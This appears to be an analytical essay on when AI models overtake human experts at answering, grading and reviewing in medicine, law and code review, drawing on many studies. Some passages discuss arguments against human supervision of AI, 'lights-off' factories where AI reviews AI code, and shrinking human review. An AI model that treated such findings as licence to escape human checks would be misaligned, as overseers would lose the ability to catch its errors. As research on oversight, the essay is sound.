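How a model's answer is presented can change how well doctors review it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans. GPT-4 got 65% to 80% of these right, depending on how the researchers asked and counted. Radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without help, while the bare answer made no clear difference. A ranked list of five possible diagnoses misled radiologists most. When the top entry was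 wrong, they still gave it as their answer in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with about 30% for wrong answers that came with step-by-step reasoning. With only 20 cases, these rates come from a handful of errors, but they suggest that a hospital could raise c by changing what appears on the screen.

Review may also help with one question and harm another on the same patient. In the hoarseness study, the clinicians' sensitivity to cancerous and precancerous lesions rose from 53.9% to 75.0% after they saw the model's category. The model's category alone identified 74.3%. Of the patients without such lesions, the clinicians correctly cleared 88.1% and the model 85.0%. The two sets of figures weight patients differently, so the small differences mean little, but there is no sign that review did harm on the question that matters most to the patient. A separate alert, which the clinicians did not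 see, detected 85.7% of the lesions but raised more false alarms.

The largest doubt is about how realistic the tests are. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a 2026 review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, in which models beat people in only 33% of direct comparisons. Models won less often as tasks became more realistic and clinicians more experienced. Many of those studies must have used older models, so the 33% is probably too low for current ones. The effect of realism is harder to dismiss. Whoever writes up a case has already done much of a doctor's work by deciding which facts belong in it. Nkansah and colleagues mention a study using cases from real patient records, in which general-purpose models did worse than doctors, and worse still when they had to gather the information step by step.

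*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. An AI listened and suggested diagnoses and questions. The doctors' top three diagnoses included the right one 74.6% of the time with the AI and 62.3% without it. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not, though the difference was not statistically significant. The AI was a commercial product made by Medsys AI, which employed one of the researchers.

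### The argument that supervision will lower accuracy

In August 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published the essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. In line with these figures, they argue that AI alone may soon give better care than doctors, with or without AI, in the parts of medicine that consist of thinking. They expect AI alone to be ready for some clinical work, perhaps much of it, by 2030.

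Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) argues that a doctor who supervises a better model will probably harm the patient's care. It claims that models already do better than doctors at taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatments and managing some chronic diseases. It also cites the meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which adding people to a more accurate AI made results worse, and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which doctors working with AI did not outperform AI alone. It offers algorithm aversion and loss of skill as explanations.

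Some of the evidence for the first claim comes from unequal comparisons. OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. A Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as doctors, but the doctors worked without colleagues, textbooks or internet access. One of the better results comes from a trial with real patients, where a voice-based AI got people with diabetes to their best insulin dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. However, adjusting insulin is a narrow task with a clear target, unlike most of medicine.

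A selective reviewer can improve on a model that is more accurate than she is, so the essay's step from "the model is better" to "supervision makes it worse" does not follow from the arithmetic. The trials suggest that this matters less in practice than in theory. The dermatology doctors had a margin of about five points, and the clinicians in the hoarseness study had none. For written cases, the essay's step seems close to correct.

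Two of the four authors have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, which uses AI in medical care, and Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai Health and OpenAI. Readers therefore have a reason to check the selection of studies, but these interests do not affect the counts in the trials above, which other researchers produced.

American medical associations take the opposite position. The American Medical Association (AMA) calls AI "augmented intelligence" to stress that it should assist doctors, and the American College of Physicians says it should complement doctors' decisions, not replace them. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians have to be in the loop, and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. *Six physician groups push back on claims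 that AI is better informed* (Littrell, 2026) reports that the AMA and five specialty societies objected in October to descriptions of AI as smarter than physicians. Doctors also have an interest in the outcome, and even if patients prefer a doctor, that would not show that the doctor makes the diagnosis more accurate.

The strongest objection is that the data come mainly from written and simulated cases, which Emanuel and colleagues concede. They also list studies in which doctors matched or beat AI, such as in diagnosing an intermittent heart rhythm disorder and in cases with atypical features. Atypical cases matter a great deal for review, because a model that learned from typical descriptions may fail on them in ways an experienced doctor would notice. If so, c would be higher in a clinic than in these trials. But doctors in a clinic also face distractions and time pressure, which would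 presumably lower c, and no trial has measured the net effect.

In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), Robert Wachter, a physician whose book argues for doctors aided by AI, agrees with the essay that AI will learn to turn a messy real case into an accurate summary. Many doctors had thought only people could do this. He disagrees about what follows, because doctors do much besides diagnosing and choosing treatments, and he expects patients to keep valuing that work. Two other physicians, Parsons and Rodman, make a related point in an article described in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). They think a person must weigh a patient's circumstances, accept the risk of a treatment and answer for the outcome, however accurate AI becomes. These arguments support keeping doctors involved, but they don't give a reason to let doctors change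 a model's diagnosis.

### Loss of skill

Loss of skill among doctors could bring the review crossover forward even if models stopped improving. Medical Economics reports that researchers have documented a decline in skill among endoscopists, the doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, after they had worked with AI-assisted colonoscopy. This evidence comes directly from practice, but it covers only one procedure, which depends on watching a screen for small growths. It is unclear how far the finding applies to diagnosis from a patient's history.

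We can use the dermatology figures to estimate how much a similar decline could matter there. Every correction in that study came from a doctor who knew the answer before she saw the model's. If doctors lost a quarter of those right answers after some years of relying on AI, they would correct 23 of the model's 92 errors instead of 31, c would fall from 34% to 25%, and the break-even point would drop from 76% to about 71%. They might also defer to the model more often, which would lower h and offset some of the loss, but they would then be adding less of their own knowledge.

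Doctors in training may be the most exposed. In the lung study, pathologists with less than five years' experience in the subspecialty gained 12.5 points from the model, while their senior colleagues gained 4.4. AI therefore gave the most help to doctors who still have the most to learn, and they may learn less if they always see the model's answer. A hospital could require doctors to record their own diagnosis before they see the model's. This would keep them in practice and would produce the data needed to measure c and h, provided the model was not given the doctor's diagnosis first.

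### The three crossovers in medicine

On written diagnostic cases, models had passed the answering crossover for general doctors by 2024, when GPT-4 alone outscored the physicians in the trial by Goh and colleagues. They had passed it for specialists by mid-2026 at the latest on dermatology questions and difficult kidney cases. Models had also overtaken pathologists on four lung tasks at one hospital. There isn't enough evidence to say that models have passed the crossover for patients whom a doctor examines in person.

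Nobody can yet say when AI models overtake doctors as graders. Medical studies increasingly use AI graders, but they treat doctors' ratings as the standard. For example, *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) used physicians' ratings of 110 cases to calibrate a model that then graded thousands of reports. Like the design of *EuroExec*, this design cannot show that a model grades better than the people who set the standard.

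The review crossover has probably passed for written cases and for some image tasks. Everett and colleagues, whose doctors took part between December 2024 and January 2025, found no clear difference between aided doctors and the model alone. By 2026 aided doctors were clearly behind the model alone, by about 5 points on skin questions, 6 in lung pathology and 20 on kidney cases. A date of 2025 seems reasonable for written diagnosis, give or take perhaps a year. For breast screening and ordinary consultations the date is unknown and will remain so until a trial includes a group for whom the AI's answer stands without a doctor's review. Rules on liability, licensing and payment currently make such a trial hard to run.

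## Law from research to grading

A later scan can settle whether a patient had a clot, but many legal questions have no such test. Two courts can disagree about the same facts, and a higher court may change the answer years later. Some legal work has answers anyone can check, such as what a contract says or which statute applies, and the most direct comparisons between lawyers and AI cover this kind of work.

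### Legal tasks and research questions

The testing company Vals AI ran two of these comparisons in 2025. The first, in February, covered seven kinds of task and used more than 500 examples that law firms helped create. LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First of Its Kind Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that the lawyers thought they were doing ordinary client work and that Vals AI graded the answers automatically. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that the lawyers came from Cognia Law, an alternative legal service provider rather than a traditional firm.

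AI products beat the lawyers at extracting data from documents, answering questions about them, summarising them and analysing transcripts. The best product and the lawyers tied at 80.2% on putting events in order. The lawyers did better at redlining (marking changes to a contract) and at research in EDGAR, the US database of company filings. On EDGAR research, they scored 70.1% and the only AI product tested scored 55.2%. Vendors chose which tasks to enter, and LexisNexis withdrew from most of its tasks after Vals AI had written the report, so the results may make AI products in general look better than they are.

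The second study, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), put 200 questions about US law to three specialised legal products, to ChatGPT and to lawyers from an American firm. The lawyers had two weeks and could use any research tool except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40% and presentation for 10%. The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall, and the lawyers 69%. On accuracy alone, the AI products scored 79% to 81% and the lawyers 71%, according to LawNext.

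These figures are shares of the available points, so 71% does not mean that the lawyers got 29% of the questions wrong. The lawyers had fewer scores of zero than the AI products. Vals AI thinks the lawyers' answers were often correct but too short to include everything in the reference answer. A client who only needs the right conclusion might therefore see a smaller difference than the scores suggest. Vals AI reports that the AI products led on 150 questions by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers led by an average of 9 points on the questions where they did better. Those margins would put AI about 21 points ahead overall, roughly three times the published lead, so we should not rely on them.

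Lawyers still did better on four of the ten types of question, mainly where the answer depended on context, on several states' laws or on weighing sources against each other. One question asked about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed broker in California. The lawyers recognised it as a securities question and got full marks. Some of the AI products treated it as a real estate question, and their scores ranged from 3% to 80%.

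The largest legal research companies, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, did not take part, and vLex withdrew before publication. The AI answers date from July 2025, so they are a better guide to when models caught up than to how far ahead models are now.

### Answers that law professors preferred

Law teachers have compared AI with their colleagues on questions that leave more room for judgement. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, published in May 2026, Stone, Salinas and colleagues had 16 American professors write 40 questions that a contracts student might ask after class. The professors wrote answers, then judged 2,918 pairs of human and AI answers without knowing which was which. They preferred the AI answer about 75% of the time. They flagged 3.5% of AI answers and 12.1% of their colleagues' answers as harmful to students' learning. The AI tools were Google's Gemini 2.5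 Pro and NotebookLM, according to a Reuters report quoted in beSpacific's *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*.

The 75% measures preference, not correctness, because nobody scored the answers against an independent key. The researchers matched the AI answers to the human ones in length and structure, which removes some obvious reasons for preferring the AI answers. The harm flags come closer to measuring correctness, but they also depend on what the professors believed, so professors would not flag an error common among contracts teachers.

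The models did about as well as the best professor in the group, so the 75% shows only that they beat a typical colleague. Sarath Sanga, one of the researchers, says in Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* that two opposing legal arguments can both be good. The study tested whether AI could meet the professional standard by which lawyers judge each other's arguments, and found that it did on short answers for students.

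Hiding the source was essential. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), lawyers and law students consistently rated documents labelled as human work more correct than those labelled as AI work. A lawyer reviewing a model's draft at work usually knows where it came from. If she distrusts it for that reason, she will probably overturn more of its correct answers, which raises h.

### GPT-5 and 61 federal judges

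AI's clearest numerical win in law is also the hardest to interpret. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had given to 61 US federal judges. A driver badly injures his passenger in an accident in one state, but both people live in another. Kansas law caps the passenger's damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, while Nebraska law allows the full $750,000. The judge has to decide which state's law applies.

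In half the versions, the court sits in Wyoming, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. In the other half, it sits in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both people lived. They also varied where the accident happened and whether the driver or the passenger seemed more sympathetic, which made eight versions.

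GPT-5 reached the outcome that the experiment defined as legally correct in all 200 runs, compared with 52% of the time for the judges. The 200 runs were 25 attempts at each of eight versions of one case, so they show that GPT-5 was consistent on this case but are weak evidence about its error rate on others. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, and the older GPT-4o scored 90%. GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it always followed the South Dakota standard and never the Wyoming rule.

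Posner and Saran doubt that all the judges' departures were errors. The South Dakota standard lists several factors to weigh, including where the injury happened, and they think it allows more than one outcome. One judge chose Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment had all been in Kansas. That is a recognisable legal argument, although it counted as wrong in the experiment.

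The Wyoming versions avoid most of this dispute because the Wyoming rule is hard to interpret in more than one way. The differences that Posner and Saran report for each version imply that judges followed the law about 77% of the time under the Wyoming rule and 45% under the South Dakota standard, counting each version equally. GPT-5 therefore still leads on the Wyoming versions, where the answer is fairly clear, but by about 23 points instead of 48. Only a small number of judges decided each version, so the 77% is rough.

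Some judges probably made mistakes, such as misreading where the passenger lived. Others may have been trying to avoid an unfair result. Overall, 31% of the judges applied the cap on damages, although the law, as the experiment defined it, required this in 46% of their cases. The shortfall was larger under the flexible standard than under the rule. Many American judges consider such caps unjust, and 14 state supreme courts have struck them down. Klerman and Spamann ran their experiment in 2017 and 2018, and the Kansas Supreme Court held the state's cap unconstitutional in 2019, so an answer key that was correct during the experiment would be wrong today.

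The same problem arose in an earlier experiment, *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), in which GPT-4o decided an appeal in a war crimes case that 31 federal judges and a group of law students had also decided. When precedent supported the conviction but the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, compared with 91% of the students and 40% of the judges. On this evidence, the model decided more like the students than the judges. Posner asked in a lecture, "Would you want law students to be judges?", according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

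Whether the answering crossover has happened for judges depends on the answer key. Graded against formal legal doctrine, GPT-5 scored 100% on the accident case and the judges scored 52%. If the key is instead whatever an experienced judge decides, the same GPT-5 answers score 52%, because GPT-5 agreed with a judge exactly when the judge followed the doctrine. No model could overtake judges by that standard. To grade against the just outcome, someone first has to decide whether capping the passenger's damages is just. More data would make these scores more precise but wouldn't settle which answer key to use.

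### Grading law exams

Exam grading is the closest thing in law to a test of the judging crossover. Kevin Cope and colleagues, including Posner, had a language model regrade final exams from American law schools. When the model had a detailed rubric, its grades had a correlation of up to 0.93 with the professor's, where 1 is a perfect correlation. University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* adds that agreement was sometimes close to that of professors regrading their own exams later.

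That is impressive, but it doesn't show that the model grades better than professors, or even that it finds the same answers good for the same reasons. Law professors disagree a great deal. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of research on grading legal answers, describes a 1968 study in which 17 professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of a single professor's grade was 0.58, where 1 would mean no disagreement. The average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96. The standard formula for the reliability of an average is

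R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of graders and r the reliability of one. It gives 0.81 for a panel of three.

The same figures imply a limit on how closely a perfect grader could match one professor. If a professor's grades have a reliability of 0.58, a model that always gave the true grade would correlate with them at only about 0.76, the square root of 0.58. A professor with a detailed rubric is probably more consistent than those in 1968, so the limit would be higher today. Still, a correlation of 0.93 probably means that the model had learned one professor's priorities from the rubric. That is useful to the professor, but a second professor might disagree with both the first professor's grades and the model's.

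AI grades can also correlate highly with human grades while being uniformly too generous. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o graded three AI-written papers for a Polish legal exam. It gave them 85, 88 and 90 points, more than the human examiners had given, and barely distinguished a much weaker paper from two better ones. Results also vary by exam. *GradeLegal* (2026) cites a study of criminal law exams in which the best correlation between AI and human grades was about 0.06.

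The average grade from a large panel is probably the best available standard for exam grading, but it would still be too low for an unusual answer that most graders wrongly reject. German law requires examiners to accept a defensible, well-argued solution even if it differs from the expected one. Nagl found no study that had tested AI graders on such answers.

### What reviewers add

Few researchers have measured what happens when practising lawyers correct a current model's answers. The closest experiment used law students and an older model. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied debt cases in Los Angeles in which the defendant never responded. A court can then rule for the company claiming the debt only if the paperwork meets a list of legal requirements. For example, a sworn statement must support the date of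 the last payment, and the company must have sued within four years of that date.

The researchers built an assistant on GPT-4.1 that judged each requirement and highlighted the passages it relied on. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without it. Averaged over seven requirements, the students were right 88.4% of the time without the assistant and 93.7% with it. The assistant alone was right 92.6% of the time.

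Students using the assistant were more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though the difference was not statistically significant. This result is more encouraging than those from the medical trials, where doctors reviewing a more accurate model made its answers worse. One likely reason is that reviewers here can easily check an answer by reading the highlighted sentence to see whether the date is there. The answer key may also have favoured the students a little, because three law student research assistants set it by majority vote and could have misread documents in the same ways.

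Worledge and colleagues say that users caught most of the assistant's mistakes, so c was above 50%. If c was between 50% and 90%, the accuracy figures imply an h of about 3% to 6% and a break-even point of 94% to 95%, only about two points above the assistant's accuracy. A newer model might already exceed that break-even point, unless reviewers have also become better at leaving right answers alone.

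Reviewers in a real court may catch much less than the students did. Court attorneys spend about four minutes on a case, while the students had up to ten. The students also worked from an explicit checklist, which the court doesn't normally use. In a sample of 92 requests, the researchers found six with defects serious enough to rule out a judgment, and the court had approved all six.

Another trial reversed the roles and had AI revise people's work. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, Bednar, Cleveland and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 100 law students at the University of Minnesota to summarise legal materials with or without AI. Both groups then wrote a memo applying the law, without AI, and finally used AI to revise it. After the revision, weaker memos had improved but stronger ones had got worse.

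This decline could mean that AI replaced good reasoning with something more ordinary and that skilled writers failed to reject its changes. But we would also expect it from noisy grading, because a memo that scored well partly by luck will tend to score lower the second time, even without revision. Everyone revised with AI, so there was no comparison group to show how much of the decline would have happened anyway.

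The trial found less loss of skill than its designers expected. Students who had used AI for the summary later wrote better memos than those who had not, when neither group could use it. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* warns that the effects of relying on AI for longer are still unknown.

### Invented citations

People can still easily catch citations to court cases that do not exist. Language models sometimes invent these citations, and lawyers have included them in court filings. By October 2025, Vals AI had counted more than 370 filings with invented citations or faulty legal analysis from AI. Stanford Law School's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* reports more than 1,700 legal cases with invented material. Courts have punished some of the lawyers responsible.

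A reviewer can usually find an invented case by searching for it in a legal database. For this error alone, c should be close to 100% and h close to zero, so the check would still help even if the model were very accurate. The search takes more patience than expertise, and a program connected to the database could do much of it. Deciding whether a real case supports the argument is harder, and a lawyer could also reject a sound citation when doing so.

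These counts show that some lawyers signed filings without making a check that would have taken minutes. The correction rate for those filings was zero, even though the lawyers were able to find the errors. The counts don't give an overall error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many invented citations went unnoticed.

### How far each crossover has come in law

For typical legal research questions, July 2025 is a reasonable date for the answering crossover, at least against lawyers who work without AI. It may have come earlier, since AI products already led on most document tasks in February 2025. Lawyers still led on redlining and company filings that month, but those results are poor evidence about models in late 2026. For judicial decisions, there is no date to estimate until people agree on which answers are correct.

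There is also no date for when models will become better judges of legal work than experts. Models can reproduce a professor's grades about as well as some professors reproduce their own, which makes them good substitutes for that professor but not better judges.

Students checking debt cases with a GPT-4.1 assistant had probably not reached the review crossover. That task may be close to it, though checking for invented citations should remain useful after that point. The crossover date for contracts, legal advice and court arguments is unknown. Law firms could start to estimate it by saving each AI draft and the lawyer's corrected version and having a separate panel score both, but the panel would first have to agree on which corrections were improvements.

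## Coding, where reviewers look for bugs and accept patches

Programmers can run code to see whether it works, which is a quicker check than lawyers have for a memo. They usually propose a change as a pull request, which is a set of edits (a patch) with a short description. A colleague reads it, comments on anything that looks wrong, and approves it once the author has dealt with the comments. The author then merges the patch into the main code. Reviewers look for bugs and also consider whether the code will be easy to maintain and whether the project needs the change.

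Tests do part of this work automatically. A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, so without a formal proof, the code is checked only on cases someone thought of. A function that averages a list of numbers might pass tests on two ordinary lists and crash on an empty one. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that stronger tests rejected 18.6% of 14,446 AI-written patches that had passed the original tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problem reports from open-source projects. Stronger tests can also be wrong, for example when they fail a working patch because it gives a helper function a different name from the one they expect. A reviewer is therefore most useful for catching the errors that tests miss.

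### CriticGPT and paid reviewers in 2024

OpenAI tested early on whether a model could do the reviewer's job. In June 2024, McAleese and colleagues described CriticGPT in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each bug. The team then used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to critique code.

The trained critics caught more bugs than contractors whom OpenAI paid to review code. Raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring ChatGPT mistakes. But the critics also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

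So in this experiment, people already added little to the number of bugs found. They helped by removing false alarms. But the contractors were reading unfamiliar code, and a colleague who knows the project might find bugs they could not.

### A benchmark of bugs that people had found

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, October 2026) tested AI review agents on real bugs, and is the closest thing to a dated series on what human reviewers still add. In a "lights-off" factory, AI both writes and reviews the code, with little or no human supervision.

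The researchers collected two kinds of bug from open-source projects. Reviewers had pointed out the first kind before the change was merged, and the author had fixed it. To find these, the team applied simple filters to 1.4 million comment threads, sampled 8,639 of those that passed, and had a language model discard comments that were not about bugs, which left 865. Reviewers had missed the second kind, and someone had reported and fixed it later. The team traced each fix back to the change that introduced the bug, which gave 689 usable cases. The final benchmark has 500 bugs of each kind from 98 projects. When the researchers checked 40 by hand, they judged 37 valid.

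Each agent received the proposed change and the project as it stood at the time, but did not know that the change contained a bug. It listed its findings in order of severity, and three AI judges decided by majority whether any of the top five described the known bug. The judges agreed closely with people on a sample of 40 reviews.

The table shows four of the ten models. Opus 4.6 represents February 2026 and Opus 5 represents July. Yang and colleagues report the combined figure only for Opus 5. The other combined figures and the last column are calculated from their results.

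| Model | Bugs reviewers had caught | Bugs reviewers had missed | All 1,000 bugs | Model and reviewers combined | Added by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% | 68.2% | 20.5 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% | 74.5% | 17.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 58.3% | 73.3% | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% | 82.1% | 10.2 |

On these figures, the reviewers' contribution halved in five months. With 1,000 bugs, the margin of error on each overall rate is about three points, so the rise from 47.7% to 71.9% is far too large to be due to chance.

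The human detection rate is much less reliable. Yang and colleagues report 50% only because they chose equal numbers of bugs that reviewers had caught and missed. The combined rate for Opus 5 depends on the same choice, since it adds the 50% that reviewers caught to 64.2% of the 50% they missed. They note that their search found similar numbers of both kinds, but it used different filters for each, so this only weakly supports the 50% figure.

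We can still compare agents and reviewers without knowing the true human rate. Suppose reviewers catch a share q of all the bugs that eventually come to light. Opus 5 then catches 0.796q + 0.642(1 − q) of them, which is more than q if q is below about 76%. For Opus 4.6, the threshold is 47%. So in February the best agent beat only reviewers who caught fewer than about half of these bugs, and by July it beat all but very thorough ones. The comparison leaves out bugs that nobody has noticed.

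### False alarms and unfamiliar code

The benchmark has no false-alarm rate, because the researchers did not check whether findings that don't match the known bug are mistakes or different real bugs. This matters because Opus 5 wrote an average of 6.3 findings per review, compared with 2.3 for Opus 4.6. If we count only the first finding in each review, detection rose from about 36% to 42%, a gain of 6 points instead of the 24 when all findings count. The longer lists contain more of the known bugs, but someone has to read the other five or so findings in each review and decide whether to act on them.

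People now do much of this sorting. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 89% of surveyed developers said they check whether AI comments on the changes they review are valid. The sorting may also distract them. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find more minor issues but no additional serious ones, and saved them no time. The combined rates in the table are probably somewhat too high, because they assume that reviewers using AI would still find everything they found without it.

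Agents also did worse on private code. The researchers built 800 more tasks from two very large code bases at one company, where detection was up to 25.5% lower. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the edits, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. Finding others required knowing how the rest of the system worked. This difference in visibility explained about a fifth of the gap in detection. Models may also have seen some of the open-source code in training, which would make the main results too favourable.

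The agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Most of the bugs they missed were in files they had opened. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the author's description both said it worked as intended. A colleague who knows what the code is supposed to do could catch such an error, but might also believe the description. Human reviewers were better than agents at catching maintainability problems and worse at catching severe bugs.

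### Wrong patches that pass the tests

Errors that tests miss are harder for AI reviewers to catch. In November 2026, Shen and colleagues gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 AI-written patches for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the original SWE-bench tests. According to stronger tests and a re-check of the labels, 55 were wrong and 35 were correct. The models could read the code and run their own tests, and each reviewed every patch at three levels of effort.

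Opus 5.5 at high effort did best, but it still accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches (45%). It rejected only 2 of the 35 correct ones (6%). At low effort, it accepted 67% of the wrong patches. The other two models accepted 49% to 78% of them, depending on effort.

About one in six Django patches that pass the original tests fails the stronger tests. At that rate, Opus 5.5 would reject about 14 of every 100 patches, including 5 good ones, and accept 86, including nearly 8 bad ones. The share of correct patches would rise from 83.3% before review to 91.2% among those it accepted. A human reviewer who looked only at the rejected patches would miss the bad ones that Opus 5.5 accepted.

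The study may be too harsh on the models. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original problem report may not have required the behaviour that the failing test checked. The report clearly required it for only 6. A Claude model made these classifications, and no person checked them. If they are right, some of the patches that Opus "wrongly" accepted were reasonable solutions, and the dispute is about what the project's maintainers wanted, which they can judge better than any outside reviewer, human or AI.

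Memorization also complicates the results. Given only the problem reports, Opus 5.5 reproduced 67% of the changed lines in the official fixes that weren't in the reports, so it had probably seen many of these fixes in training. In reviews where it appeared to rely on that memory, it accepted 71% of wrong patches, compared with 46% in other reviews. Harder patches could account for some of this difference. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses an AI reviewer to approve code, though their results are unfavorable to that approach.

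### Short programs with a full specification

AI reviewers are far more accurate when the task is small and the requirement is written down. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six models judge 1,036 short Python and Java programs. The models accepted about 1% of the buggy programs. They rejected 10.6% of the correct ones when they gave just a verdict, and 16.0% when they also had to explain the problem and propose a fix.

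Many of these rejections were justified. Farrag searched for inputs that break the supposedly correct programs and eventually found faults in 79 that had passed an earlier audit. A systematic check of rejected programs confirmed 39 of these, and in 29 cases a model had already named the fault. With corrected labels, the false-rejection rates fell to 3.7% and 5.9%. The check concentrated on programs the models had rejected, which tends to favour the models, but the counterexamples are easy to verify.

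Farrag repeated an earlier study by Jin and Chen, in which models rejected 60.7% of the correct programs when asked for an explanation and a fix. Farrag's models rejected 20.3% under the same scoring. Newer models probably explain much of the improvement. Both studies also used a faulty answer key, because the tests for one of the three benchmarks contained checks that never ran.

The results also suggest roughly what would happen if someone applied every AI fix without checking it. The models rejected about 99% of buggy programs, and 93.1% of their fixes to those programs passed the tests, so c was about 92%. They rejected 5.9% of correct programs, and 28.9% of their fixes to those programs failed or did not run, so h was about 1.7%. At these rates, the AI reviewer would improve a set of programs until about 98% of them were correct. But most of the bugs were planted, and the rare errors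 of a very strong model would be harder to fix.

Neither study included human reviewers, so neither can show when reviewers stop improving on the models. Together they suggest that a person adds little by checking a short function against a clear specification. Human review is more likely to matter for patches to large systems, where tests have already caught the obvious errors and only the maintainers know some of the requirements.

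### Twice as many changes and less human review

Companies have cut back on human review without waiting for this evidence. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling each developer's output with AI. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. He, Agarwal and colleagues attribute about a 1.5-fold rise to developers' own use of AI, and cannot say how much of the rest AI caused.

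The number of changes tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% of changes to 84%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found the same trend elsewhere. Across 224 organisations working on AI, human comments per line had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of their early-2024 level on changes made with AI, and to 46% on other changes.

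Despite this, the share of changes that undid an earlier change (reverts) did not rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

It is weak evidence that human review had been adding nothing. Developers often fix a bug with a new patch instead of reverting the old one, and some bugs take months to surface. Small changes in quality would also be hard to detect. Suppose 5% of merged changes contained a serious bug and developers reverted a tenth of those. If weaker review raised the share with serious bugs to 6%, reverts would rise from 0.5% of changes to 0.6%. At the company's average of about 7,000 changes a month, that is 42 reverts instead of 35, which is within normal variation.

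Even a truly flat bug rate would have several possible explanations. Automated reviewers may have caught the bugs people used to catch, the code may have improved, or the reviews people stopped doing may have been superficial. Automated review reached everyone at about the same time, so the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### How models compare with skilled programmers

The evidence on writing code is clearer than the evidence on reviewing it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined this as the length of task, in the time skilled people take, that a model completes half the time. They timed people on a range of tasks, ran models on the same tasks and fitted a curve that can be written as

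probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

where t is the time people take, H is the model's time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the probability is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the model works for two hours, or that it can be relied on for every two-hour task.

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Models also usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. This direct comparison is more relevant to the answering crossover than the 27-hour figure, because a time horizon doesn't show how often people fail.

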